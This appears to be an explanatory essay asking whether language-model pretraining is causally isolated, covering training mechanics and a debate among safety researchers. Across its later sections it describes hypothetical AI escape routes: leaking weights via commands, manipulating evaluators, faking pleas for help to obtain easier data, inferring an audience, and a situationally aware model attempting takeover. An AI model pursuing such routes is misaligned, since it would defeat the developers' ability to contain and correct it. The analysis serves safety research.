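# Is language model pretraining causally isolated from the outside world?

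## What happens in a pretraining run, and what isolation would mean

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training a large language model. A neural network processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. The model gets most of its knowledge and its general command of language from this stage. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that uses tools.

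A common view is that a model can't affect the world during pretraining, because its outputs go only into a loss calculation. Whether this is true matters for how companies guard unfinished models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches its Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training on rewards for a model's own attempts at tasks) for its latest models intended for deployment. The company had considered its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, along with internal deployments, its highest-risk workloads, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Plain text prediction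 gives a model no such access, but whether the model affects the outside world still depends on the details of the run.

### One training step

The most complete public descriptions of pretraining runs come from teams that release their data and logs along with their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six such models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

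A pretraining run starts from a corpus already stored on disk. Software has split the text into tokens and saved each one as an integer. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes one common format, a flat array of these integers plus an index file that points into it. At every step, a program called the data loader reads the next batch. For the largest K2 model, each batch held 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 33.6 million tokens, and pretraining took 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens.

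Developers usually also fix the order of the batches in advance. The K2 Team shuffled its web documents with fixed random seeds. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a much smaller project that built a model for Luganda, defines record $i$ of the run as item $\sigma(i)$ of the dataset, where $\sigma$ is a seeded pseudorandom permutation. If the run stops, the loader resumes from the exact position where it left off.

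The network then runs a forward pass, which is one run from input tokens to output scores. At every position in every sequence, it produces one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The K2 vocabulary has 250,624 tokens, so a single step produces about 8.4 trillion logits.

The softmax function turns the logits at a position into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

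$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy vocabulary has four tokens, and their logits at one position are 2, 1, 0 and -1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to about 11.48. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

Suppose the second token comes next in the stored text. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is $-\ln 0.237 \approx 1.44$. The loss would have been 0.44 if the first token had been correct, and 3.44 if the fourth had been. For comparison, the largest K2 model's loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of its first phase, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.41 on the correct token.

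The gradient measures how the loss would change if each logit moved slightly. For softmax with cross-entropy it has a simple form: the probabilities, minus 1 at the correct token. In the example that gives about 0.64, -0.76, 0.09 and 0.03. Training moves against the gradient, so this position pushes the second logit up and the other three down, the first most of all because it had taken most of the probability. (If one could move the logits themselves by exactly these amounts, the probability of the second token would rise from 0.24 to about 0.53.)

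Training changes the logits only by changing the weights. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the loss, and combines the contributions from all 33.6 million positions into one gradient. An optimizer, here the standard method AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients, converts that gradient into a small change to every weight. The step leaves behind slightly different weights, the optimizer's updated averages and a few summary numbers such as the loss. Then the loader takes the next batch.

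### Scoring text and writing text

Nothing in that sequence writes any text. The reason is teacher forcing: at every position the network receives the true preceding tokens, whatever it predicted earlier. In the notation of *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t})$$

where $\mathbf{y}_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that really came before position $t$ in the corpus.

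Suppose a document contains the words "the capital of France is Paris, on the Seine", and the network puts most of its probability on "Lyon" where "Paris" belongs. The loss at that position is high, but the input at the next position still contains "Paris". "Lyon" exists in the computation only as one large probability in a list of a quarter of a million. Because all the inputs are known beforehand, the network can score all 8,192 positions of a sequence in a single pass.

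During sampling, a program draws one token from the network's probabilities, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, say that critics of language models often confuse this procedure with teacher forcing, and their formal definitions separate the two. They illustrate the difference with the way errors build up. If each sampled token has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens exceeds 0.86, and every token after the first error is predicted from a prefix that contains it. Under teacher forcing, an error adds to the loss at its own position, but the next position still gets the correct prefix.

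A model in pretraining can generate text, because training and generation use the same weights. Anyone who saves a copy and runs a sampling loop on it will get text, however poor. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) separates the two procedures where most practitioners would, with training checking predictions on true prefixes and end-to-end evaluation letting the model continue from its own output. The training step itself produces no text, so a pretraining run contains no model-written text unless someone also samples from the model during the run.

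### The machinery around the loop

In every large run, engineers surround the training loop with other programs, because over several weeks hardware fails and training sometimes goes wrong. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining phase of its 32-billion-parameter model took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. Even the trainer in *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), a library for teaching and small-scale research, has metrics and checkpoints built in.

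A metric logger copies numbers out of the loop while training continues. Ettinger and colleagues gather metrics asynchronously and in batches for speed. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a separate metrics server that logs continuously for each micro-batch, a small slice of the full batch, and records signals from individual "experts" (the subnetworks that divide the work in this type of model). *K2-V2* (2025) lists the three main signals watched during training of the K2 Team's previous model: the loss, the size of the gradient and the size of the weights.

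A checkpoint saver writes copies of the model to disk. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) explains that a full checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer's state and the step number, which the run needs in order to resume. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, deleted most of them over time and kept one from roughly every 5,000 steps for evaluation. A scheduled job also copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, so copies of the partly trained model's weights routinely left the training cluster.

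Evaluation jobs load those saved copies and run benchmarks on them. Some benchmarks only score text, much as training does. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of benchmarks to guide base-model development. One set of its tasks measures the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer. In another set, the model writes code and a program executes it.

People on call, and the monitors that alert them, also affect a run. Every 30 minutes the loss monitor in *K2-Horizon* checks the most recent 35 minutes of loss values. If ten consecutive steps all exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2, it restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. A looser test only sends a notification. In one episode the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The monitor resumed the run from the nearest checkpoint, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538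 spiked there again. Rolling back further fixed that stretch, but the problem recurred later in the run, which resumed more than forty times from a single later checkpoint before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The team had deliberately left the monitor without a guard against such repeats, because engineers can see from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint needs attention.

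Gradient descent runs inside an outer loop of restarts, changes of settings, choices of data and decisions about which run to keep. The people in this loop act on numbers that depend on what the network computed.

### What isolation would mean

Influence can pass into a pretraining run or out of it, and only the outward direction is in dispute. Inbound influence is everything the world puts into the model. Ettinger and colleagues trained on a 5.9-trillion-token mix of web pages, academic papers, code and other material. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining data are synthetic, including solutions that two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, generated for mathematics problems. Other AI systems therefore shaped the K2 run quite heavily, but they wrote their text before the new model learned from it, so their influence gives the new model no way to act on anything.

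The contested kind of influence is outbound, where the content of the model's own computation reaches people or systems outside the training loop. Causal isolation is the claim that nothing a model computes during pretraining changes anything outside the run except the weights the run produces. That claim is too broad to test as stated, but it can be split into three narrower claims that are testable.

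1. The inputs do not depend on the outputs. The same batches would arrive in the same order whatever the network predicted.
2. No output is executed. No program turns the network's predictions into a command, a call to a tool or running code.
3. No output is read. No person, and no program outside the loop, receives the content of the predictions.

The evidence for the first claim is good. One test is whether a different network would have received the same data, and *K2-Horizon* reports something close to this test. Its 3.7-billion-parameter and 36-billion-parameter models, which differ in architecture as well as size, saw the same batches at every step. So did the 7-billion and 32-billion models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-preparation flaw that also supports the claim. The data for each training phase was stored in 16 equal pieces, with duplicate samples at roughly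 the same offset in each, and the loss dipped 16 times per phase, at regular intervals, as the loader reached them.

The outer loop weakens the first claim somewhat. A loss spike can cause the run to go back and repeat earlier steps, and the K2 Team says it uses its evaluation findings to guide later data and training stages. So the claim holds almost exactly for an uninterrupted stretch of training, but less exactly for a whole development program.

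The second claim clearly holds for the training step. A program would need a token or some other usable output from the model before it could execute anything, and the step passes the model's predictions only to the loss calculation. By contrast, in the later reinforcement learning stage, the K2 Team has the model act in a sandbox, use a search engine or talk with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the outcome. Exceptions during pretraining would most likely be in the evaluation jobs, since some benchmarks run the code that a checkpoint writes.

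Taken literally, the third claim is false, because the loss is a function of the predictions, and both the monitor and the engineers at the K2 Team act on it. A defender of isolation presumably means that nobody receives enough of the predictions' content for it to matter. This weaker claim is plausible for a single loss value averaged over 33.6 million positions. It is less obvious for finer-grained logs, and it is false for an evaluation job whose generated text somebody reads.

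These claims can fail separately. A benchmark that executes generated code makes the second false, but the first still holds if nobody changes the data in response. If text from a checkpoint were added to the corpus for the same run, the first would be false even if no person read that text. All three claims concern outputs, but a computation also draws power, produces heat and takes time, so a run could satisfy all three and still physically affect its surroundings.

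## The case that pretraining cannot affect anything outside itself

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who writes about AI safety, set out a version of the argument for isolation in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), when OpenAI's GPT-2 was the best-known large language model. In 2023 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, reached a similar view by examining how a training run uses its computing power. A full argument needs to address both Byrnes's main question, whether a model in training could gain anything by influencing the world, and Barak's, whether it has the opportunity to do so.

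### A predictor without an output channel

Byrnes writes about self-supervised learning, the general method that includes next-token prediction. In this method, a system learns to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest. He considers how dangerous a superintelligent system would be if developers built it by this method alone, with no reinforcement learning. He labels the post as brainstorming.

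Byrnes first observes that the output channel "is not part of the training". In reinforcement learning, developers take a model of the world, attach an output channel through which the system acts, and optimize the two together. Self-supervised learning produces more or less just the world model. Byrnes grants that this model technically has an output, its predictions for the hidden data, but he regards them as incidental. Developers will later want a more useful output, such as answers to questions, and that output plays no part in the training.

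A reinforcement learner also has a reward that it might learn to manipulate. Byrnes gives the example of a question-answering system that gets its reward by making self-fulfilling prophecies. A text predictor has a kind of reward too, but it depends on how well the predictions match a stored document.

Byrnes attaches conditions to his claim that such a system would be safe. Only one concerns pretraining: developers must fix in advance what data the system will see, which parts it must predict and in what order. The others concern the finished model. Developers lock it so that it can't go on learning, and they use it only to answer questions. They phrase those questions as hypotheticals about a world without advanced AI and get the answers through a wrapper around the ordinary prediction interface.

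Byrnes raises the objection that a system that optimizes its predictions might manipulate people, or hack its own machine, to receive easy files containing only zeros. Choosing every file before training starts answers this objection, because no prediction can then bring the system an easier file. Byrnes also argues that gradient descent is backward-looking and so wouldn't encourage such schemes, although he later noted that he had become less confident about this part of the post.

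The argument doesn't depend on the model being ignorant or simple. Byrnes had earlier proposed a system that wouldn't know it was an information-processing system, but by the time of this post he considered that precaution unnecessary. In the comments, he said he expected future predictors to search through ideas internally, for example when completing the phrase "The proof of this theorem is". He didn't think this kind of search was dangerous in itself, and compared it to code that looks for a substring in a string.

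Byrnes claims only that, under his conditions, the system won't use its knowledge to plan towards consequences in the real world. He calls such planning the worst thing that could go wrong, but not the only one. He also mentions that information could leak into the model by accident. If a memory chip took longer to read ones than zeros, and the model had access to the timing, it would use the timing to predict better. Byrnes considers this harmless and expects ordinary security practice to fix it, so even his version of the argument relies partly on competent engineers.

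### No opportunity to act

Barak's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) separates intelligence from agency. A forklift lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter, but it has no aims of its own. Barak thinks of GPT models the same way, because the vast majority of the computing power spent on them goes into one task, continuing a sequence from its beginning. A huge range of problems can be posed as this task, for example by giving a model a year of physics papers and asking it to predict the next one. He thinks a model that kept improving at the task would arguably become arbitrarily intelligent and still be a generic problem-solver with no goals. He doesn't deny that people can build agents on top of it, through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or just a prompt.

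Barak applied this idea to safety in the comments under *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), a post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Barak wrote that he wasn't worried about an AI "escaping" in the near future, so regulators should focus on deployment and leave research and training alone. Karnofsky asked how he could be so confident about what the next systems couldn't do.

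Barak answered that even the models of 2023 could supply commands that would leak their own weights if somebody ran the commands on the right server, but that this didn't mean a model would escape spontaneously during training. He estimated that 99.9% of training consists of optimizing a simple loss function over static data. In that setting, he said, there is "no opportunity for the AI to act" and the model isn't trained for any kind of agency.

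There is also an economic reason to expect this setting to last. In a reply under the forklift post, Barak pointed out that developers can't get trillions of training signals by having a model act and then wait for a reward. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 671-billion-parameter model trained on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, which took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens per second. Stored text can be read from disk that fast, but human users and websites can't respond at anything like that speed. A developer who wanted feedback from the outside world on each prediction would lose most of pretraining's efficiency.

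Barak's 99.9% figure describes 2023. He showed no calculation, but the order of magnitude looks right for the period, since post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours in the DeepSeek-V3 budget, about 0.2%. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that, after a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning, post-training its coding model used more compute than pretraining the base model.

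These shares measure how much of the compute goes to the static stage, and the claim about pretraining itself doesn't depend on them. If a pretraining step gives the model no way to act, that is true whether such steps take up 99.9% of the compute or 40%. The newer figures do weaken Barak's broader conclusion that training as a whole gives a model little chance to act.

### Two further points about what comes later

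Barak accepted that a second phase often follows pretraining, in which developers may build an agent on top of the model. He thought this phase involved little interaction with the outside world, and that far fewer bits should pass back and forth than are needed to encode the model. He reasoned that the number of parameters in a model is roughly equal to the number of predictions it makes during pretraining, and much larger than the number it makes afterwards.

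A rough calculation shows what the bound can do. Suppose a model has $N$ weights stored at $b$ bits each, and it writes $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. The text carries at most $T \log_2 V$ bits, so, leaving compression aside, it can spell out the weights only if

$$T \log_2 V \ge N b$$

The largest K2 model has 375 billion weights. Its vocabulary has 250,624 tokens, so each token carries at most about 18 bits. At 16 bits per weight, the model would have to write about 335 billion tokens to copy itself out as text. The same limit applies to incoming text, so a small amount of interaction can't supply most of the information in the weights. This fits Barak's picture of an agent whose intelligence comes almost entirely from static data.

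But the bound only rules out smuggling the whole model through a narrow channel, and a short message can still have a large effect. The weight-leaking commands that Barak mentions might be 60 characters long, or 480 bits, and if somebody ran one, the weights would leave over the server's network connection. His premise that models make few predictions after pretraining is also out of date, for the same reason as the 99.9% figure.

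Barak also argues that others might be able to detect an escaped model because running it would take a great deal of computing infrastructure. His example is a model of around 100 trillion parameters that simulates a thousand scientists, and he suggests that a human might find it easier to escape from prison and hide than such an AI would. At one byte per weight, a single copy would fill the memory of 1,250 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The argument is much weaker for smaller models, since nine such chips could hold DeepSeek-V3. Karnofsky thought it was a good point, but saw no sign of an effort to track escaped models and wasn't confident that one would come in time.

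The case for isolation doesn't depend on the information bound, which is about interaction after pretraining, or on the hardware requirement, which matters only once the weights are somewhere else.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument in its strongest form has six premises, though neither Byrnes nor Barak wrote it out as a formal proof. Two premises describe the mathematics of the training step, and four describe how a laboratory runs it. Premises 3 to 5 are the three testable claims about a run's inputs and outputs.

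1. The training step uses what a forward pass produces only to calculate the loss and the gradient. (Mathematics)
2. The gradient changes only the weights and the optimizer's stored averages. (Mathematics)
3. The inputs don't depend on the outputs. (Laboratory practice)
4. No program executes an output. (Laboratory practice)
5. No person or outside program reads enough of the outputs to act on them. (Laboratory practice)
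6. The computation has no physical effect, for example through power use or timing, that carries its content to anything outside. (Laboratory practice, including the choice of hardware)

Conclusion: pretraining is causally isolated, with the weights it produces as the only exception.

The argument's greatest strength is that its mathematical premises hold for a model of any ability. Suppose a network, however capable, puts almost all its probability on the first word of a command that deletes files, but the stored text has an ordinary word there, to which the network gave a probability of 0.001. The loss at that position is about 6.9. The gradient makes the command less likely and the ordinary word more likely, and later predictions are conditioned on the stored text rather than the command. In a batch of 33.6 million positions, as in the largest K2 run, this one adds about 0.0000002 to the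 average loss.

Real training steps are a little more complicated than "a simple loss over static data". The DeepSeek-V3 run also trained the model to predict tokens further ahead and added a very small penalty for using experts unevenly. After every step, a separate rule adjusted a number attached to each expert, making overloaded experts less likely to receive tokens and underloaded ones more likely. Part of DeepSeek-V3.2's continued pretraining taught a new component to imitate the network's own attention pattern. This component selects the earlier tokens that the network should attend to, and its training target came from the model's own computation, not from the stored data. So the premise about what a step changes needs to include a few more internal settings, and Byrnes's condition that developers fix every target in advance isn't strictly met. But the conclusion still holds because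 all of these values stay inside the run.

The premises about laboratory practice are true only while people keep them true. An engineer could add a few lines to the training program that publish the model's top predictions on a web page, without changing the equations for the loss or the gradient. How well the premises hold also varies between runs. The DeepSeek-V3 team reports no rollbacks, whereas the K2 run restarted many times, so the K2 model's performance affected the sequence of batches more. The training step can't affect the outside world, but a whole run could if the laboratory set it up differently.

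Barak seems to treat isolation this way too. He wanted regulation to keep training, testing and deployment separate so that no developer would cause an "accidental deployment". He was open to rules on cybersecurity during training, and wondered whether GPUs might one day have a feature like Intel's SGX, which shields a program's memory from the rest of the computer.

His remark about agency also supports a fallback argument in case one of the practical premises fails. The loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the stored text. If the developers fixed that text in advance, affecting the outside world can't lower the loss. Training therefore gives the model no practice in doing so, even if it has a way to. The inference from this to how a trained network will behave is empirical, and less secure than the mathematics of the loss. One reader of the forklift post replied that enough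 training on prediction would produce agency anyway, especially if the text recorded the actions of earlier versions of the same model.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky's worry about theft applies to the pretraining period. He argued that even if an AI never escaped, malicious people might steal it, and that it wasn't safe to assume AI-enabled defence would offset every AI-enabled attack. Barak agreed that hackers were a concern during training. Checkpoints exist throughout a run, so a thief needn't wait for it to end. But the thief would be the one acting, and the harm would come from running the model somewhere else afterwards. Theft is a good reason to guard a pretraining run, but it isn't evidence against any of the six premises, because the isolation argument's conclusion makes an exception for the weights.

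Karnofsky's point about security threatens the argument more. He liked the idea of security requirements for AI laboratories, but thought good security was too difficult and inconvenient to come about by default. He expected the security around AIs to have plenty of holes, some easier for an AI to find and exploit than for a human. Such a hole could be a logging program that records more than anyone intended, or an evaluation job with an open network connection. Either could make one of the practical premises false.

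Finding and exploiting a hole normally takes some trial and error, though. During a training step, a model can't send a request, look at the response and try again. Under teacher forcing, it doesn't receive its own previous guess as input. Karnofsky's point therefore applies much more strongly to a checkpoint that is writing text or using tools in an evaluation than to a network that is only scoring stored documents.

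He was also unimpressed by the comparison between the compute used for pretraining and the compute used to make an agent. Pretraining might teach a model in detail what a person would do to find vulnerabilities and overcome obstacles. Developers could then quickly turn the model into a very capable agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a goal and carries out its outputs. His example was Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play Minecraft and seemed competent without vast amounts of training on the game, though he admitted he didn't understand the system well.

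Barak agreed, writing that developers are still OK as long as they add no scaffolding, and need to start worrying once they begin to adapt the model. The two think the danger starts at about the same point, but they differ over how reassuring that is. Karnofsky does not challenge the premises about the training step in his reply, but he does show that the share of compute is a poor measure of risk, because a stage that uses 0.1% of the compute could create most of the danger. The timing of the scaffolding also matters, because if a laboratory attaches tools to a checkpoint to test it halfway through pretraining, the adaptation that Barak worries about starts before the run ends.

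The rest of the exchange is about post-training. Karnofsky worried that a model might learn to deceive the people whose approval it seeks. Barak replied that some tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities, have objective measures of success, and Karnofsky answered that an objective measure like making money could reward deception too. He still saw no reason to be confident that escapes weren't coming soon, but he was judging AI development as a whole and never argued that a model could act through the pretraining step itself.

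## The case that a pretraining run is not sealed

Karnofsky worried about holes in a laboratory's security but did not raise concerns about the training step itself. People who reject the claim of isolation make two different arguments. Some accept that the training step is isolated but argue that the run around it is not, because engineers test unfinished models and read what those models write. Others think a capable enough model might find a way to affect the outside world during the step itself, even though it is only scoring stored text. A laboratory can check the first argument by listing every person and program that receives a checkpoint's output, but such a list cannot settle the second, which depends on what future models might be able to do with a forward pass.

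### People and programs around the step

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, summarized the argument about the run when someone asked how a laboratory could test a new model for danger if the model might already be dangerous. The commenter replied that most of the danger comes from running the model, usually many times in a row to generate text, and connecting the results to something that acts in the world, such as an internet connection or a human reader.

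Engineers can do this with a partly trained model at any point, asking harder questions and sampling longer answers as the run goes on. The commenter guessed that large laboratories have standard protocols for such tests, but that they mainly want to measure ability and don't see a few tokens from a heavily sandboxed model (one restricted to an environment that keeps it away from other systems) as a hazard. A model with superhuman skill at manipulation could escape by manipulating the person reading its answers. The commenter suggested that laboratories may at some point have to treat evaluators as part of the sandbox's boundary and consider how to contain them after contact with such a model.

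This argument applies to pretraining, since a partly trained model can be a checkpoint from any stage. It is against the premise that no person reads enough of the outputs to act on them. It doesn't require a hardware flaw, but it does require a model that can manipulate someone through a test answer. The commenter offered no evidence for the guess about protocols.

In *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Erik Jenner argues that three properties people usually associate with training don't always occur together: the weights change, mistakes do little harm, and the developers know what data is coming. Mistakes do little harm if the developers have sandboxed the model or don't use its outputs for anything important. But a developer can keep updating a model after release, and a robot can damage itself while it learns. Jenner also mentions WebGPT, a version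 of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to answer questions with a web browser, as a model that had no sandbox during training.

Jenner expected such exceptions to become more common. A model may be useful well before its training ends, so developers might start using it internally while still improving it, particularly if the run is long. A reader proposed a separate testing phase, with fixed weights and perhaps a copy of the web on an isolated network. Jenner liked the idea but doubted that anyone could sandbox a very powerful system.

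He never discusses pretraining specifically, and he calls the two-phase picture a pretty good approximation for the time being. His remark about long runs still applies to some extent, because pretraining a large model takes weeks and a team could use any saved checkpoint during that time. It's less clear why anyone would prefer a half-trained text predictor to a finished older model, so his scenario probably fits the later stages of training better.

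Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power. Carlsmith notes that a model can escape human control while it is still in training in the ordinary sense, for example during pretraining, fine-tuning or evaluation before release. He doesn't describe how a model would escape at any of these stages. He makes the remark as part of a point about terminology, because he thinks what matters is whether a model can escape and reliably recognise the opportunity, and that "training" and "deployment" are misleading names for this distinction.

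Most of Carlsmith's study assumes reinforcement learning, although he says the discussion mostly applies to next-token prediction. He also thinks the case for expecting models to understand their own situation is strongest for systems that do real tasks in live contact with the internet. A model in pretraining has no such contact. His remark about next-token prediction shows that he considers an escape during pretraining possible, but it gives little reason to think one is likely.

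In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing just before release. Its concerns are theft of the model, misuse by employees, and AI agents that sabotage research, copy their own weights elsewhere or recruit human supporters. METR adds, in a single sentence, that the risks from such agents could arise even while a developer is training or fine-tuning them. That wording is broad enough to include pretraining, but the examples describe agents working inside a company.

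METR recommends that laboratories test for dangerous abilities earlier in development, which in pretraining means sampling from checkpoints. Earlier tests give earlier warning, but they create a difficulty for anyone who takes the sandbox-border argument seriously, because each test is also a chance for a checkpoint's text to reach a person or for its code to reach a machine.

### Openings from inside the step

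Byrnes himself made the argument about the step. Soon after his post on the safety of systems that only predict, he described a way they might fail in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), which he also labelled brainstorming. His central concept is the interactive environment, in which "the system's inputs are a function of its previous outputs or internal states". A system in such an environment partly determines the data it predicts.

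Developers could deliberately let a model's outputs determine what it trains on next. Byrnes imagines asking a future system to name a promising solar cell material, then immediately training it on journal articles about that material. This would be reasonable, because the system could then answer follow-up questions better. But he concedes that the language models of 2019 were not in an interactive environment, since developers had downloaded the documents and fixed their order beforehand.

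This concession is nearly the same as the premise that inputs don't depend on outputs. Byrnes's definition is slightly broader because it also counts inputs that depend on the system's internal states. The difference matters for the interactive environments that he thinks developers might create by accident:

- Somebody watches the system's predictions during training. The system comes to believe that if it "predicts" a plea for help, in which it claims to be suffering inside a GPU, the reader may give it an easy file of zeros.
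- Somebody inspects the system's internal logs. If the system has imagined a particular series of things, that person restarts it with different inputs.
- The computer's memory gives off radio signals when the system thinks about a certain type of zebra, and the signals eventually change its inputs. (Whether real memory chips could do anything like this is a question for physics.)

The watched predictions and the logs would violate the premise that nobody reads enough of the computation to act on it, and the radio signals would violate the premise about physical effects. Byrnes offers all three as illustrations and doesn't estimate how likely they are. The existence of a loop also doesn't prove that a model would use it. In the comments, a reader called interstice disputed that gradient descent would encourage such predictions.

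In each of Byrnes's cases, something leaves the training run and then changes what comes in. The first step alone is enough to break causal isolation. If an engineer read the plea for help and felt sorry for the model, the model would have affected the outside world even if nobody changed the data. The second step matters because it could let a predictor benefit from its effect on the world.

Read literally, Byrnes's definition covers some modern runs. Whenever the K2 Team's loss monitor sent the run back to an earlier checkpoint, the next batches depended on the model's previous outputs. This loop could carry little more than a decision to restart, far less than a plea for zeros, but Byrnes's definition sets no minimum on how much a loop must carry.

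In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes gave a more ordinary example. Suppose a system learns to predict a live stock ticker while people secretly watch its predictions. When it predicts that a price will rise, they buy the stock, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falling prices. Its predictions of a fall therefore turn out wrong more often than its predictions of a rise, and it gradually stops predicting falls. This can happen through ordinary learning from errors, without any planning by the system or any knowledge that people are watching.

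This can't happen with a corpus that developers fixed in advance, since buying a stock today doesn't change a price in a stored document. It could happen if developers trained on live data and acted on the predictions during training. Byrnes suggests three ways to avoid the problem. People can leave the predictions unread until learning is over, or read them but take no action that could affect the system's inputs. They can also give the system a record of what they did, so that it learns the real cause of the price changes.

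### How Byrnes would close the openings

The first remedies in Byrnes's 2019 post aim to keep a system from thinking that it is in an interactive environment. How hard this is depends on how the system might find out. It could stumble on an accidental interaction, for example by making a prediction that somebody happens to react to. Byrnes considers this a tractable cybersecurity problem, in which developers need to make such accidents so hard to find that the system never finds one.

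If the interaction is deliberate, developers have more options. They can fix the training data before they start. They can roll the network back to an earlier state between an output and the input that it influenced. Or they can place a "new file" marker between the two and clear the system's short-term memory there. Byrnes also suggests checking whether the system has learned any connection across the marker. If $x$ comes before the marker $n$ and $y$ comes after it, the two should be independent given the marker:

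$$P(x, n, y)\,P(n) = P(x, n)\,P(n, y)$$

(Byrnes writes the condition more loosely, without the factor $P(n)$.) He thinks all these methods are messier than they sound, but bets that at least one would work.

Byrnes is much less confident about a system that infers it has an audience without ever having encountered one. A system with broad knowledge of the world and some information about its own processing might infer that it is an AI. From information about how people tend to use AIs, it could then infer that somebody was probably reading its predictions, even if nobody ever had. Byrnes told a commenter that this was the part that kept him up at night.

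He considers three ways to prevent the inference. Developers could remove everything about advanced AI from the training data, which he calls utterly impossible. They could build a system that doesn't know it is an information-processing system in the universe, an idea that he likes but can't formalise. Or an overseer could watch the system's model of the world as it forms and delete any link between the system's own operations and its knowledge of how people use AI, but he sees no way to do this.

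The worry that a model could infer it has an audience has become harder to dismiss since 2019, because modern corpora include web pages and academic papers that describe in detail how laboratories train and monitor models. The inference is dangerous only if the model's predictions also have some way to affect the outside world. If nobody is reading, a model that "predicts" a plea for help has only made a bad prediction. But the inference does weaken the reply that finding a security hole takes trial and error, which teacher forcing rules out. A model that had reasoned its way to an audience might need only one lucky attempt.

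Another of Byrnes's remedies is to let the system learn about the interaction but keep that information out of its predictions, perhaps by limiting how far ahead it reasons. He thinks this is easy for deliberate interactions, where developers know what limit to set, but very hard for accidental ones.

Byrnes's most thorough remedy is to isolate the system completely until training ends. Developers would lock it in an underground bunker and run it under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The system might still try to manipulate anyone it guessed was listening, but Byrnes writes that "nothing bad will come of it". After training, the developers would take the system out and use it to answer questions. They would still have to make sure that it contained no manipulative booby traps, which he thought might be easier than worrying about every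 possible interaction. If all of this failed, the last resort would be to abandon the pure predictor and build an agent whose goals match human values.

Real pretraining runs are far less isolated than Byrnes's bunker. A sealed version of the K2 run would need its loss monitor, and some substitute for the engineers' judgement, inside the bunker. The bunker is most useful as a standard of comparison, because it is roughly what a laboratory would have to build to make causal isolation literally true.

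By 2021 Byrnes was slightly optimistic that developers who followed good practice could keep a purely predictive system from doing anything manipulative, though he stressed that he had no proof. He had also come to think that prediction alone probably wouldn't produce human-level AI, so he cared about the question mainly because such a predictor might be one component of a larger agent.

### A model that becomes aware partway through a run

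Both arguments become more pressing if a model can understand its own situation before training ends. Situational awareness usually means that a model knows that it is a model, that developers are training it, and how the training works. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, a LessWrong post written before GPT-5 existed, describes a hypothetical GPT-5 with this awareness and goals of its own. The model has just finished training and is undergoing evaluations. It expects its developers to fine-tune it into a version with different goals, and it suspects that competitors are training rival models.

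The post credits another LessWrong user, Raemon, with pointing out that such a model could be aware before the evaluations. The first time would almost certainly be "in the middle of training", although a footnote calls this a gut estimate that a little new information could change. The post does not call this pretraining, but it effectively is, since the model has not yet gone through the stage that will turn it into an assistant.

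A commenter on the post supplied the reasoning. If a model can become aware within a single run of the network, this will presumably happen during training, because the ability is unlikely to appear only at the last step. If the ability were equally likely to appear at each step of the largest K2 model's pretraining, the chance of it first appearing at the last step would be 1 in 450,000. But awareness might require more than one run, in which case it might first arise after training, when somebody builds the model into a program that lets it prompt itself repeatedly. The commenter didn't know which would happen first.

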